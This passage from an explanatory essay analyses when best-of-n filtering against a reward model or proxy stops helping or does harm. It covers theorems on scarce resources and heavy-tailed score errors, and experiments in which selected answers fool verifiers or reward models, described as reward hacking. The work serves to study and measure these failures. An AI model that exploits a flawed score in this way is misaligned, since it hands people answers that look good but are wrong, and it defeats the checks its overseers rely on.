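This rises to 1.12 at a clarity of 0.89, then falls to 1.00 for the clearest possible draft, which has no room for the conditions the patient needs to know about. The decline starts at a score that 1 draft in 25 reaches, much sooner than in the disc with radius 3, because this base model writes far more outputs near the boundary. The loss is also smaller, and the clearest draft is still more useful than a random one.

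The result is worse if the base model's drafts are already at the limit. Suppose they are spread evenly along the curve p² + c² = 1, so that more clarity always means less completeness. The average usefulness of a random draft is then 1.27. Best-of-10 lowers it to 1.12, and further samples push it towards 1.00. But the correlation between clarity and usefulness is now only about 0.20, so a developer who checked the proxy on a few hundred ordinary drafts would have little reason to use it. The correlation was 0.59 when drafts could fall short of the curve, so clarity looks like a good proxy because the base model's drafts have room to improve in both clarity and completeness.

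### The theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalized the argument from scarce resources as a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A constraint limits how much is feasible overall, and every attribute uses up some of that limit. The person gives a robot a proxy that rewards only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps increasing the proxy for as long as it can.

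Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total utility is the sum of the four. The squares of these quantities can add up to at most 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement, since well-being in particular is very hard to measure. When they optimized this proxy, total utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly. It ended below its starting level whichever two quantities the proxy counted.

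Suppose the proxy is revenue plus engagement, and the goal is those two plus diversity and well-being. Revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. Shifting resources towards the proxy raises the total to 20 when all four stand at 5. If the shift continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each. The total has then fallen to 14.1, even though the proxy has risen throughout, from 2 to 14.1.

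Their first theorem states that if the optimization settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. This is because, if a missing attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on something the proxy counts. That would raise the proxy further, so the optimization would not have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that being at a minimum need not be a disaster, so their second theorem gives the conditions for one. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or undesirable, and at least one attribute missing from the proxy must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimizing any such proxy eventually takes total utility below any given level.

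They also give a sufficient condition for this to happen. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the extra utility from a small increase in it, divided by how much of the constraint that increase uses up. If sensitivity falls towards zero as an attribute grows, trades that were worthwhile at first become bad later. (The condition also requires that the attributes contribute separately to utility and to the constraint, and that the amount of the constraint used up by increasing an attribute never becomes negligible.) Falling sensitivity is fairly common. For example, the first warning in the patient's answer may prevent an injury, while a fifth rewording for clarity adds almost nothing.

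### What the theorem leaves out for filtering

The result holds for any method that optimizes the proxy completely, meaning that the robot either reaches the proxy's highest feasible value or raises it without limit. Filtering with best-of-100 usually stops well short of the highest possible score, and the model doesn't include a base distribution or a number of samples. In the disc example, the same kind of boundary can start to do harm after a hundred samples or after fifteen thousand, so it matters a lot where the filtering stops.

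The qualities of a written answer also can't fall without limit. The number of warnings in an answer, for instance, can't fall below zero. In the example of clarity and completeness, usefulness therefore can't fall below 1.00. The harm to the patient might still be large if the missing warning was the one about her kidneys, but that depends on the stakes of the question and doesn't follow from the theorem.

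The assumption that the proxy ignores some attributes entirely is probably the least realistic one for reward models. A reward model scores the whole answer, and the score will usually respond at least a little to most of the qualities people care about. Even a small response can be enough to keep strong filtering from reducing usefulness. If the score in the example were clarity plus a quarter of completeness, the highest-scoring draft would have a usefulness of 1.21 instead of 1.00, and no milder filter would do better on average. The danger is greatest for qualities that the score misses completely, such as an error that neither the rater nor the reward model can detect.

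The effect of a limit also depends on whether it applies to the model or to its outputs. The toy model that Sam Marks posted under Buck Shlegeris's post limits the model. Three submodules, one of which aims at text that is both true and persuasive, share a total weight of 1. Retraining for persuasiveness can give all the weight to a submodule that ignores truth. Filtering leaves the weights unchanged, and here the average truth of the selected outputs keeps rising linearly with their persuasiveness. A limited resource therefore constrains filtering only if it keeps individual outputs from scoring highly on both counts. Whether human approval and usefulness conflict in this way depends on the raters and the answers, and can't be determined from these models.

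Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that if the proxy counts the attributes with the greatest sensitivity at the starting point, any sufficiently small change that raises the proxy also raises total utility. This resembles Jenner's view that a mild filter may be safe where a strong one is not. But the proof requires efficient optimization, in which whatever the robot takes from one attribute goes into another. Random samples from a language model are not guaranteed to meet this condition, because one draft can be slightly clearer than the others and much less complete.

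## How do the score's errors decide what the top outputs are like?

A filter can go wrong even when every combination of score and true value is possible, because an output can score highly by error. The danger depends on how common very large errors are compared with very good outputs. The score can be written as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. We assume for now that X is independent of V, so a bad output is as likely as a good one to be overrated by any given amount.

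### Two explanations of a high score

Suppose half the drafts written for the patient are useful (V = 1), half are useless (V = 0), and one draft scores 5. That draft is either useful with an error of 4 or useless with an error of 5. Since useful and useless drafts are equally common, the odds that this one is useful depend only on how much likelier an error of 4 is than an error of 5.

If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, an error of 4 is about 90 times as likely as an error of 5, so the draft has a 99% probability of being useful. For a draft that scores 10, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10. Each further point of error reduces the likelihood by a larger factor than the one before, so as the score rises, it becomes more certain that part of it comes from true value.

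In the tails of a Laplace distribution, errors become less likely by a constant factor with each additional point. If that factor is e, an error of 4 is about 2.7 times as likely as an error of 5, and an error of 99 is about 2.7 times as likely as an error of 100. Any score above 1 is therefore equally good evidence that the draft is useful.

A Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom looks like a bell curve, but its tails shrink only as a power of the error. An error of 4 is 2.2 times likelier than an error of 5, but an error of 99 is only 1.04 times likelier than an error of 100. If a rater makes errors of this kind, a draft that scores 100 almost certainly did so because of a large error, and useful and useless drafts are about equally likely to get the error needed to reach that score.

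| Score | Chance the draft is useful: normal error | Laplace error | Student-t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% |
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 73% | 51% |

The last column is a calibration curve that rises and then falls, so harder selection must eventually do harm. *Whether or Where?* calculates that in this Student-t example, best-of-n works best with only 11 samples. The selected draft is then useful a little over 72% of the time. The paper's approximation for larger n implies that this falls to about 66% with 100 samples, 58% with 1,000 and 54% with 10,000. But with normal errors, the best of 100 drafts is useful about 94% of the time.

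### When the true value can be extreme too

In this example the true value never exceeds 1, so only an error can produce an extreme score. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Kwa and Thomas, 2023) covers the more general case in which V may also have a long tail.

Suppose an output's score is the sum of its value V and its error X, which are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the score is 10, the probability density of a given split between V and X is proportional to exp(−(V² + X²)/2). The exponent is −25 if each is 5, but −50 if one of them supplies all 10. Even splits are therefore far more likely, and a high-scoring output has a good deal of both value and error.

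Now let the densities of value and error both be proportional to exp(−√|x|), which has much heavier tails. For a score of 10, an even split has an exponent of about −4.5 and a split of 10 and 0 has one of about −3.2, so the uneven split is now more likely. A very high score comes almost entirely from value or almost entirely from error. Each is the source half the time if their tails are identical, but error is the source nearly every time if extreme errors are more common than extreme values.

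Kwa and Thomas's theorem makes this precise. It has three conditions:

1. V and X are independent.
2. X is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. Roughly, when the sum of several such errors is huge, a single one of them nearly always accounts for it.
3. V has a lighter tail than X by more than a linear factor. That is, the chance that X exceeds t, divided by the chance that V exceeds t, grows faster than t.

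If these hold, the average true value of the outputs scoring above a threshold t approaches the average true value of all outputs as t rises. An arbitrarily strict filter can still return outputs no better than random ones. Kwa and Thomas call this "catastrophic Goodhart", though the outcome is only as bad as not filtering.

If errors are independent of true value, filtering can't lower the average true value of the outputs, as one of the post's exercises asks the reader to show. For any fixed error x, a filter with threshold t passes the outputs whose true value is at least t − x, and removing the lowest values from a group never lowers its average. Best-of-n can't lower the average either, because it amounts to a random mixture of threshold filters of different strictness.

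The post also gives a converse result for errors whose upper tail is lighter than exponential, such as normal or bounded errors. The average true value then grows without limit as the threshold rises, whatever the shape of V's tail, provided that V has no upper limit. If both tails are heavy but V's is heavier by the same margin, the first theorem applies with V and the error exchanged, so the average error among the top outputs approaches its average over all outputs.

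So heavy-tailed errors alone do not make strict filtering useless. A rater who sometimes makes enormous mistakes may still be a good guide to research ideas if the value of a few ideas is larger still. Kwa and Thomas considered a case like this, in which someone samples proposals for AI alignment research and keeps those that people rate highly. They did not know whether the value of such proposals is heavy-tailed, and concluded that it is safest to find a rating method with light-tailed errors.

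### A score that correlates at 0.99 and still misleads

A theorem about the limit as the threshold rises to infinity doesn't show whether anyone would filter that hard. El-Mhamdi and Hoang come closer to answering this because they study the top fraction of outputs as that fraction shrinks. Normal errors produce only their weak form of Goodhart's law, and the exponential errors of an earlier example produce a plateau. The strong form, in which the correlation among the kept outputs turns negative, appears when true values lie between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law.

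Among the outputs that pass the filter, the correlation between score and quality turns negative. Outputs just above the threshold tend to be good ones that needed only a modest error to pass. Outputs far above it can only have got there through a very large error, which even a bad output can have.

This can happen even when the score looks excellent overall. Suppose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the density of the error falls as its size to the power −3.5, one of the cases El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.04, the score and true value correlate at 0.99. The averages are as follows.

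| Fraction kept | Average true value |
|---|---|
| All | 0.50 |
| Top 10% | 0.94 |
| Top 3.5% | 0.97 |
| Top 1% | 0.94 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.83 |
| Top 0.01% | 0.67 |

The best filter keeps about one output in 29. A filter that keeps one in 10,000 loses well over half of the benefit, even though testing the score on a few hundred ordinary outputs would rarely have revealed a problem. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb for such errors is to keep at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of outputs, where ρ is the overall correlation. At a correlation of 0.99, this minimum is 14%, which is more cautious than the example needs. Under this rule, keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

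### Three regimes for a bounded true value

The drafts in the first example behaved in three different ways, and *Whether or Where?* proves that these are the general pattern when the true value has a maximum and the error is independent of it. The result depends on one property of the error distribution: how much less likely an error becomes when it has to be one unit larger. Call this the price of error. In symbols, if p(t) is the density of an error of size t, the price is

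ψ(t) = −d/dt log p(t).

For a normal error with standard deviation σ, the log-density at an error of size t falls at a rate of t/σ², which increases without limit as t grows. For a Laplace error with scale b, the rate is constant at 1/b. For a Student-t error with ν degrees of freedom, the rate is close to (ν + 1)/t when t is large, so it falls towards zero.

Let λ be the limit of the price as errors become very large. At extreme scores, an output with true value v keeps its original share of the outputs multiplied by e^(λv), and the average true value at the top of the ranking tends to

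E[V·e^(λV)] / E[e^(λV)].

With normal errors, λ is infinite, which puts all the weight on the highest possible value, so the selected output approaches the best that the base model can write. With Student-t, power-law or log-normal errors, λ is zero, which multiplies every share by 1, so the selected output returns to the average of an unselected one. A finite positive λ gives a plateau in between. With Laplace errors of scale 1 and half the drafts useful, the formula gives e/(1 + e), the 73% in the table.

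The preprint also gives an exact condition for safety, which is that the error distribution is log-concave. This means that the proportional rate at which larger errors become rarer never falls as the error grows. If the condition holds, the average true value never falls as the score rises, whatever the distribution of V. Harder selection then never hurts, even if one measures usefulness on a different scale that keeps the order of the answers. If the condition fails, there is always some mix of two kinds of answer, one better than the other, for which a higher score at some point means a lower average true value.

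A simulation in the same preprint drew true values from a uniform distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, added errors of eight kinds, and selected the highest-scoring of up to 512 outputs. As the number of outputs grew, the true value of the selected output kept improving with normal errors and levelled off with Laplace errors. With Student-t errors of 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom, it rose and then fell at all six overall correlations tested, from 0.5 to 0.95.

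A higher correlation delayed and reduced the decline but did not prevent it. For errors with 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the best n from 12 to 32 and shrank the loss between that peak and n = 512 from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of true value. Errors with 30 degrees of freedom produced no decline. The theorem guarantees one eventually, but these errors are so close to normal that it would begin far beyond 512 samples. The simulations satisfy the theorem's assumptions by construction, so they show how fast its limits take effect but not whether real reward models have such errors.

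That would be hard to establish from samples in any case. If a rater's errors are normally distributed except that one output in a million gets an error from a heavy-tailed distribution, λ is zero, and stronger selection must eventually bring the average back to its unselected level. The rare errors come to make up nearly all of the extreme scores, but only about one in 10,000 batches of 100 samples would contain one.

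Whether errors count as heavy-tailed also depends on the scale of the score. A developer could replace every positive score s with log(1 + s), which would shrink the largest scores without changing which output best-of-n selects. But the error on the new scale would no longer be independent of the true value, so the theorem would not apply to it. Calling errors "heavy-tailed" is therefore informative about a filter only on a scale where they are independent of the true value, and there may be no such scale.

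### When bad outputs have the larger errors

Kwa and Thomas call the independence of value and error a really strong assumption and expect it to fail. Complicated plans are likely to have larger effects on the world and are harder to judge, so large values and large errors may go together. In other cases the best outputs may be the easiest to judge, as with a formal proof that a computer can check.

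Some readers of the post had a more basic objection. People usually worry about Goodhart's law because a proxy that works in familiar conditions measures something else in unfamiliar ones. A competent judge who approves an ordinary proposal is probably right, but her approval means little if the proposal is expertly manipulative. That kind of error does not resemble random noise added to the proposal's quality. Jenner's simple, convincing, false answers are a milder case, in which the features that make an answer score well are closely connected to those that make it false.

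Even a slight dependence of the errors on true value can undo the reassuring result for normal errors. Suppose the rater's errors are normal and average zero at every level of true value, but vary more at some levels than at others. *Whether or Where?* proves that very strict selection then returns outputs from the level with the most variable errors, even if that level contains the worst outputs.

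This follows from the formula for the normal curve. The density of a score s for an output with true value v is proportional to (1/σ)·exp(−(s − v)²/(2σ²)), where σ is the spread of errors at that value. When s is large, the largest term in the exponent is −s²/(2σ²), which contains σ but not v. The terms containing v grow at most in proportion to s. Once scores are extreme enough, a larger spread therefore raises the density more than a higher true value does.

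In a simulation of this case, the error's spread was about seven times larger for the worst outputs than for the best. With an overall correlation of 0.5, the average true value of the selected outputs peaked at n = 4 and had fallen by 1.94 at n = 512. Since the best possible value was 1.73, this fall took the average below 0, the average for random outputs. With a correlation of 0.8, the peak came at n = 32 and the loss was 0.60, even though the score ranked about 83% of pairs correctly. At correlations of 0.9 and above, no decline appeared within 512 samples.

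Equal spreads would not fully protect the goal either. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an error with mean zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, but with extreme values that are more common where the goal is lower. If the goal has no lower limit, its average among the selected outputs goes to minus infinity as the filter gets stricter.

General unreliability in the score is a poor warning sign, because it matters which outputs have the erratic scores. If errors grow as the true value moves further from zero in either direction, scores vary as much for the best outputs as for the worst, and the best are more likely to get the top scores because their true values are higher. *Whether or Where?* simulated this too and found no decline.

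### Correct and incorrect answers as competitors

Filtering answers to mathematics and programming problems can be described more simply, without referring to the score's errors. Each answer is either correct or incorrect, and the two groups have different score distributions. Best-of-n picks a correct answer exactly when the highest score among the correct answers beats the highest score among the incorrect ones. The preprint *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyses filtering as this competition.

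Suppose useful and useless drafts are equally common and both groups' scores are normally distributed. Useful drafts have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while useless drafts have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A score of 1.5 is one standard deviation above the mean for useful drafts and one and a half above the mean for useless ones, and about 79% of drafts with that score are useful. A score of 3 is four standard deviations above the mean for useful drafts but only three for useless ones, and 94% of drafts with that score are useless.

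Useful drafts have a higher average score, but useless drafts' scores vary more, so the top score is more likely to come from a useless draft when there are many samples. Picking a draft at random would return a useful one 50% of the time. Best-of-n does so about 73% of the time at n = 5, where it performs best, but 44% at n = 100 and 10% at n = 1,000.

For normal scores, Yano and colleagues distinguish four patterns:

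| Higher average score | Wider spread of scores | Accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Correct answers | Rises towards 100% |
| Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Rises, then falls towards 0% |
| Incorrect answers | Correct answers | Falls, then rises towards 100% |
| Incorrect answers | Incorrect answers | Falls towards 0% |

They also estimate when the decline in the second row sets in. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n). Write c for correct answers and w for wrong ones. The wrong answers catch up when

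μc + σc√(2 log n) = μw + σw√(2 log n),

and solving for n gives

n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)).

With a gap of 1 between the means, the estimate is:

| Gap between the spreads, σw − σc | n* |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 7 |
| 0.3 | about 260 |
| 0.25 | about 3,000 |

The formula keeps only the largest terms, and Yano and colleagues say that n* is a scale for the crossover and need not be the best n. The formula leaves out the share of answers that are correct. It also overstates the expected highest score, putting it at 3.0 standard deviations above the mean for 100 draws, when the true average is about 2.5. In the example with the drafts, n* is still surprisingly close to the best n, at 7 compared with 5. But the exponential in the formula magnifies measurement errors. A developer who measured the gap in spreads as 0.3 when it was really 0.25 would get n* wrong by a factor of more than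 ten.

The conditions for an eventual decline seem to be common. Using scores from several reward models, Yano and colleagues found that in 71% of the problem instances they examined, correct answers had a higher mean score but incorrect answers had a larger variance. In another 11%, incorrect answers had the higher mean, so if scores were normally distributed, even a second sample would be expected to lower accuracy.

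The 71% is weaker evidence of danger than it looks, partly because it includes cases where n* may be in the billions. Variance also measures spread in both directions, but incorrect answers reach the top only by scoring unusually high. On the GSM8K set of school mathematics problems, the lower tail of the incorrect answers' scores was longer than the upper tail for all six reward models. Much of the incorrect answers' extra variance on this set came from answers with extremely low scores, which a filter discards.

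The additive model is a special case of the two-distribution description. If correct and incorrect answers have the same independent errors, their score distributions have the same shape, with one shifted slightly above the other, and the three regimes follow. In general, the effect of harder selection depends more on which answers have the heavier upper tail than on whether the tails are heavy. Harder selection keeps improving accuracy if correct answers have the heavier upper tail, but drives accuracy towards zero if incorrect answers do, even when correct answers score higher on average.

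*Whether or Where?* also partly answers the objection about independence. It shows that for answers that are simply right or wrong, the calibration curve depends only on how common each score is among correct answers compared with incorrect ones, with no assumption about errors. This result covers Jenner's convincing false answers, which would appear as a cluster of very high scores in the incorrect group. Neither preprint gives a reason to expect such a cluster or a way to predict its size before someone measures it. Both also rely on a clear line between right and wrong, or on a single number for usefulness, and the patient's question may have neither.

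### Extremal failure or severe regressional failure?

Kwa and Thomas classify their result as regressional Goodhart, and its mechanism fits. The score is the true value plus noise, and strict selection favors high noise. The relationship between score, value and error is the same at high scores as at low ones, and every combination of score and value is possible.

However, it looks exactly like extremal Goodhart to a developer who observes only scores and outcomes, because the relation between them holds at ordinary scores and reverses at extreme ones. This pattern also fits Manheim and Garrabrant's model insufficiency.

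The label matters because Garrabrant gave different advice for the two types. For regressional failure, he advised taking the option with the highest proxy score. That is right for normal errors of equal spread, and for any independent errors where each extra unit of error lowers the probability density by at least as large a factor as the last. It is wrong for the Student-t errors in the first table, where a draft that scores 3 can be expected to be much better than one that scores 100. A developer who classed that failure as regressional and followed the advice would keep sampling long after more sampling had begun to do harm.

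In the exchange with Jenner, Davidad did not expect filtering to cause extremal failure, because he took the feasible region to be roughly a rectangle. Unbounded errors that are independent of value produce such a region, since any answer can get any score, but strict filtering can still lose all of its benefit there. Davidad could call this failure regressional and keep his claim about extremal failure, but he could then no longer rely on the rectangle for assurance that hard selection is safe, which is what he wanted it for.

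In practice, it matters whether the score's errors are independent of the true value. If they are, strict filtering can at worst waste the samples and return an average output. It can return outputs worse than random ones only if the errors depend on the true value, for example because scores are more erratic for bad answers or because raters find one group of bad answers especially convincing.

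## What happens when language-model outputs are filtered harder?

Only measurement can settle whether real reward models make the kinds of error that turn selection harmful. Researchers test this by keeping the base model and scoring method fixed, raising only the number of samples, n, and measuring the true value of the selected outputs. For a given prompt, adding samples can't lower the selected output's score, because the best of 100 drafts scores at least as high as the best of the first 10. True value has fallen in several of these experiments, but mostly when the scoring method was poor to begin with or researchers had deliberately damaged it.

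### The first experiments, 2021 and 2022

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe et al., 2021) gives an early example of a decline, in language models far weaker than today's. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 on school mathematics problems and trained a second model, a verifier, to predict whether a solution would reach the correct answer. They then sampled many solutions to each test problem and kept the one the verifier ranked highest. With a 6-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose until the verifier had about 400 solutions to choose from, then began to fall. They attributed the decline to longer searches eventually finding solutions that fool the verifier. Their main experiments used only 100 solutions per problem.

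Cobbe and colleagues knew the right answers, but nobody does for most requests, and paying people to judge tens of thousands of outputs is too expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which reports the experiments that Shlegeris cited in the exchange with davidad. They replaced the human judge with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and called its score the "gold" score. Gao and colleagues used this model to label about 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the labels. They ran best-of-n with each proxy, for n up to about 60,000, and recorded the gold score of the selected answers.

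The gold score rose at first and then fell, most clearly with the small proxies, while the proxy score kept rising. A simple formula fitted the best-of-n results well. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, the gain in gold score is

gain = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each proxy. α sets how fast the gold score rises at the start, and β sets how fast the proxy's faults eat into the gain. The peak is at d = α/(2β), and the gain is back to zero when d is twice as large.

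In this formula, the gain declines very slowly as samples are added past the peak. Suppose the peak is at a KL divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples. With 1,000 samples, more than six times as many, the selected answers keep 95% of the highest gain, and with 60,000 they keep 66%. Losing the whole gain would take about 24 million samples, because the KL divergence has to quadruple and it grows only with the logarithm of n. The formula can't hold for every n, because it falls without limit as the divergence grows, while the true value of best-of-n answers must eventually settle at that of the highest-scoring outputs.

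Larger proxies reached a higher peak and lost less afterwards, and the fitted constants changed smoothly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. More training data also helped. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons ranked answers little better than chance.

Gao and colleagues tested how far a reward model departs from the judge it imitates. They did not test the judge's own mistakes, which were davidad's concern. But the base model stayed the same in these best-of-n runs, so the falling gold score supports Jenner's claim that filtering alone can go too far.

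### Small proxies and noisy labels

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* reports a more recent version of the same design, with much weaker proxies. The base model, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the Pythia family of open research models, generated 12,600 answers to each prompt. AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, supplied the gold scores. The researchers trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 pairs of answers. In some runs, they added noise to 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

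In some runs, the gold score rose to a peak as n increased and then fell. In others, it fell from the first extra sample, so picking an answer at random would have been the best policy. In still others, it fell or stayed flat at low and middle values of n, then rose at high ones. The paper plots the declines but doesn't quantify them. They were more pronounced when the labels were noisy and when the proxy had less training data, though some appeared without any noise.

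These proxies were about thirty times smaller than the model whose answers they scored. Few developers would choose such a small reward model, so the runs are poor evidence of how often declines occur in practice, but they are better evidence that the rise and fall Gao and colleagues found wasn't limited to their models.

The same researchers also deliberately created a decline by taking 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and reversing the relation between score and true value among the highest-scoring ones. With only the top 5% reversed, a milder form of selection beat best-of-n by about 10% in expected reward once n reached about 50. That threshold makes sense because the highest-scoring of 50 samples comes from the top 5% about 92% of the time.

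### Mathematics problems with known answers

Experiments on problems with checkable answers need no gold model. Yano and colleagues studied 2,878 pairs of a problem and a base model, with 10,000 answers for each pair. The problems came from school and competition mathematics, formal proofs and programming contests. They scored the answers with six reward models that rank near the top of a public benchmark. To estimate accuracy at a given n, they drew n of the 10,000 answers, picked the highest-scoring one, and repeated this 1,000 times.

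As n grew, the chance that a batch contained at least one correct answer rose quickly, but the chance that the reward model picked a correct answer often rose more slowly, and in some settings it levelled off or fell. Declines were particularly common with one of the six reward models, RAMO-Llama3.1-8B. Larger batches therefore often made it more likely that the base model would produce a correct answer and the reward model would not choose it.

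*Whether or Where?* reports a similar test with smaller batches and more attention to statistical error. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems (the MATH-500 set) and 1,319 school problems (GSM8K). Four reward models scored them. When the reward models were given the question and the answer in the usual format, none of the eight resulting curves had a decline distinguishable from chance. The largest measured drop between a peak and n = 256 was 0.007, or 7 fewer correct answers per 1,000. Small declines remain possible, because the error margins include a drop of nearly 0.03 in the least certain case.

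On MATH-500 in the usual format, accuracy was still rising at n = 256 with only one of the four reward models, a 4-billion-parameter Skywork model built on Qwen3. Yano and colleagues also tested this model, and it was the main exception to their finding that scores usually vary more among incorrect answers than among correct ones. Their theory predicts that incorrect answers won't overtake correct ones at high n if their scores don't vary more, so the two studies' results agree, although one model is weak evidence.

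### A decline that depended on the input format

*Whether or Where?* also tested reward models on answers without the questions. Only one of the 16 combinations of reward model, problem set and format showed a clear decline in accuracy, which was Tulu-3 8B on MATH-500 with the answer alone. Its accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was 0.060 lower at n = 256 (95% interval 0.032 to 0.088). When the same reward model saw the same answers with the question, accuracy peaked at n = 64 and then dropped by 0.005, which could easily be chance.

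Two further tests count against the idea that a reward model can't judge an answer without knowing the question. The first kept the usual format of a user's question and an assistant's answer, but replaced the question with a note saying it was omitted. The clear decline disappeared. The second paired each answer with the wrong question. This made the ranking much less accurate than omitting the question did, but still produced no clear decline.

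| What Tulu-3 8B saw | Right–wrong pairs ranked correctly | Best n | Accuracy lost by n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74% | 64 | 0.005 (could be chance) |
| Answer, question marked as omitted | 70% | 96 | 0.008 (could be chance) |
| Answer with a wrong question | 61% | 16 | 0.010 (could be chance) |
| Answer alone | 58% | 4 | 0.060 |

The answer-only format also changed the answer's role by presenting it as if the user had written it. The reward model's training data probably included little text laid out that way, and the researchers treat this change as an important possible cause of the decline. If they are right, the decline is an unusual kind of extremal failure, because the reward model's input moved outside familiar conditions while the answers themselves stayed the same in all four tests.

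Part of the drop may also come from how the researchers checked correctness. Their program compared the final answer in a marked box with the known one. In the failing condition, the top-scored answers were shorter than the others, contained fewer equations and were less likely to have a marked final answer. Some may have contained correct reasoning that the program couldn't credit.

### Wrong programs with high scores

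The widest survey in *Whether or Where?* uses PPE, a public collection of answers and scores, and covers 13 reward models on five tasks, for 65 pairings. The tasks are competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro), following instructions (IFEval) and short Python programs (MBPP+). Four base models from 2024 supplied 32 answers per prompt, with about 500 prompts per task.

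For each pairing, the researchers compared the four top-scored answers out of 32 with the average answer. The top four were correct more often in 59 of the 65 pairings. The six exceptions were all on MBPP+, the programming task.

| Reward model, on MBPP+ | Right–wrong pairs ranked correctly | Best n | Correctness lost by n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 54% | 2 | 0.059 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | 2 | 0.043 |
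| Nemotron-340B | 48% | 1 | 0.076 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | 1 | 0.045 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | 1 | 0.171 |
| Starling-7B | 39% | 1 | 0.165 |

A best n of 1 means that every extra sample did harm. With InternLM2-7B, best-of-32 returned about 17 fewer correct programs per 100 than a random pick. The harm is well established for Nemotron-340B, InternLM2-7B and Starling-7B. For InternLM2-1.8B and Skywork-Llama-8B, the benefit of stopping earlier was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of pairings tested. Of the 13 reward models, only Eurus-RM-7B showed a clear rise followed by a clear fall, and the 95% interval for its loss is 0.018 to 0.100.

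The second column of the table matters for the dispute between Jenner and davidad. With two samples, best-of-n beats a random pick only if the reward model ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one more than half the time. The four reward models whose best n is 1 do so less than half the time. Their scores were misleading over the ordinary range of programs, so the harm at n = 32 is not extremal Goodhart. Only Eurus-RM-7B clearly shows the extremal pattern, and even at its best its score was barely better than chance.

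The first extra sample made results worse for Nemotron-340B, by far the largest of the 13 reward models, and for others, three of which have 7 billion parameters or fewer. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies do better, but they tested reward models that shared one set of labels. Their finding evidently doesn't extend to every large reward model on every task.

The harm also depended on which model wrote the programs. When Eurus-RM-7B scored programs by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its top four were correct 0.130 more often than average, and best-of-32 ended only 0.011 below its peak. When it scored programs by Claude 3 Haiku, its top four were correct 0.127 less often than average, and best-of-32 ended 0.178 below its peak. The other five reward models in the table also helped with some base models and harmed with others. Testing a reward model on one base model's outputs therefore doesn't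 show developers that it can safely filter another's.

The highest-scoring incorrect programs looked finished but didn't work, much like Jenner's convincing false answers. Compared with other incorrect programs, they were about 13% longer and slightly more likely to run without syntax errors, define the requested function and include a description of it. They also more often came with explanatory text outside the code. The comparison can't show that these features caused the high scores, because programs differ in many ways at once and all six reward models scored the same programs.

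As a control, the survey included a rule that scores answers by length alone. Its four top-scoring answers were worse than average on all five tasks, so the method can detect a bad score outside programming. The exact count of six is less certain because it depends on how many top answers are included. With only the top two, one pairing on the science questions joins the list, and with the top eight, Eurus-RM-7B narrowly drops off it.

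### Deliberate errors in a robot's simulator

Researchers can also control the score's errors directly. Khattar, Liu and colleagues did this with a simulated robot in a 2026 preprint, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*. The robot's control model, π0.5, turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short movements, and a simulator predicted the outcome of each and scored it for progress and safety. The robot then carried out the highest-scoring one.

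Khattar and colleagues put one of three errors into the simulator used for scoring. The positions of objects were wrong, typically by about 10 cm in each direction, or the simulated arm responded too strongly, or it responded too weakly. The environment in which the robot acted stayed accurate, so they could count how often the robot actually completed a task safely.

Averaged over all 60 tasks and the three errors, more proposals still helped:

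| | One proposal | 75 proposals, faulty simulator | 75 proposals, accurate simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed safely | 43.8% | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| Attempts that broke a safety rule | 10.3% | 9.1% | 4.5% |

The errors eliminated about half of the gain in safe completion and roughly four-fifths of the reduction in violations. Both measures still improved, but by less than they could have.

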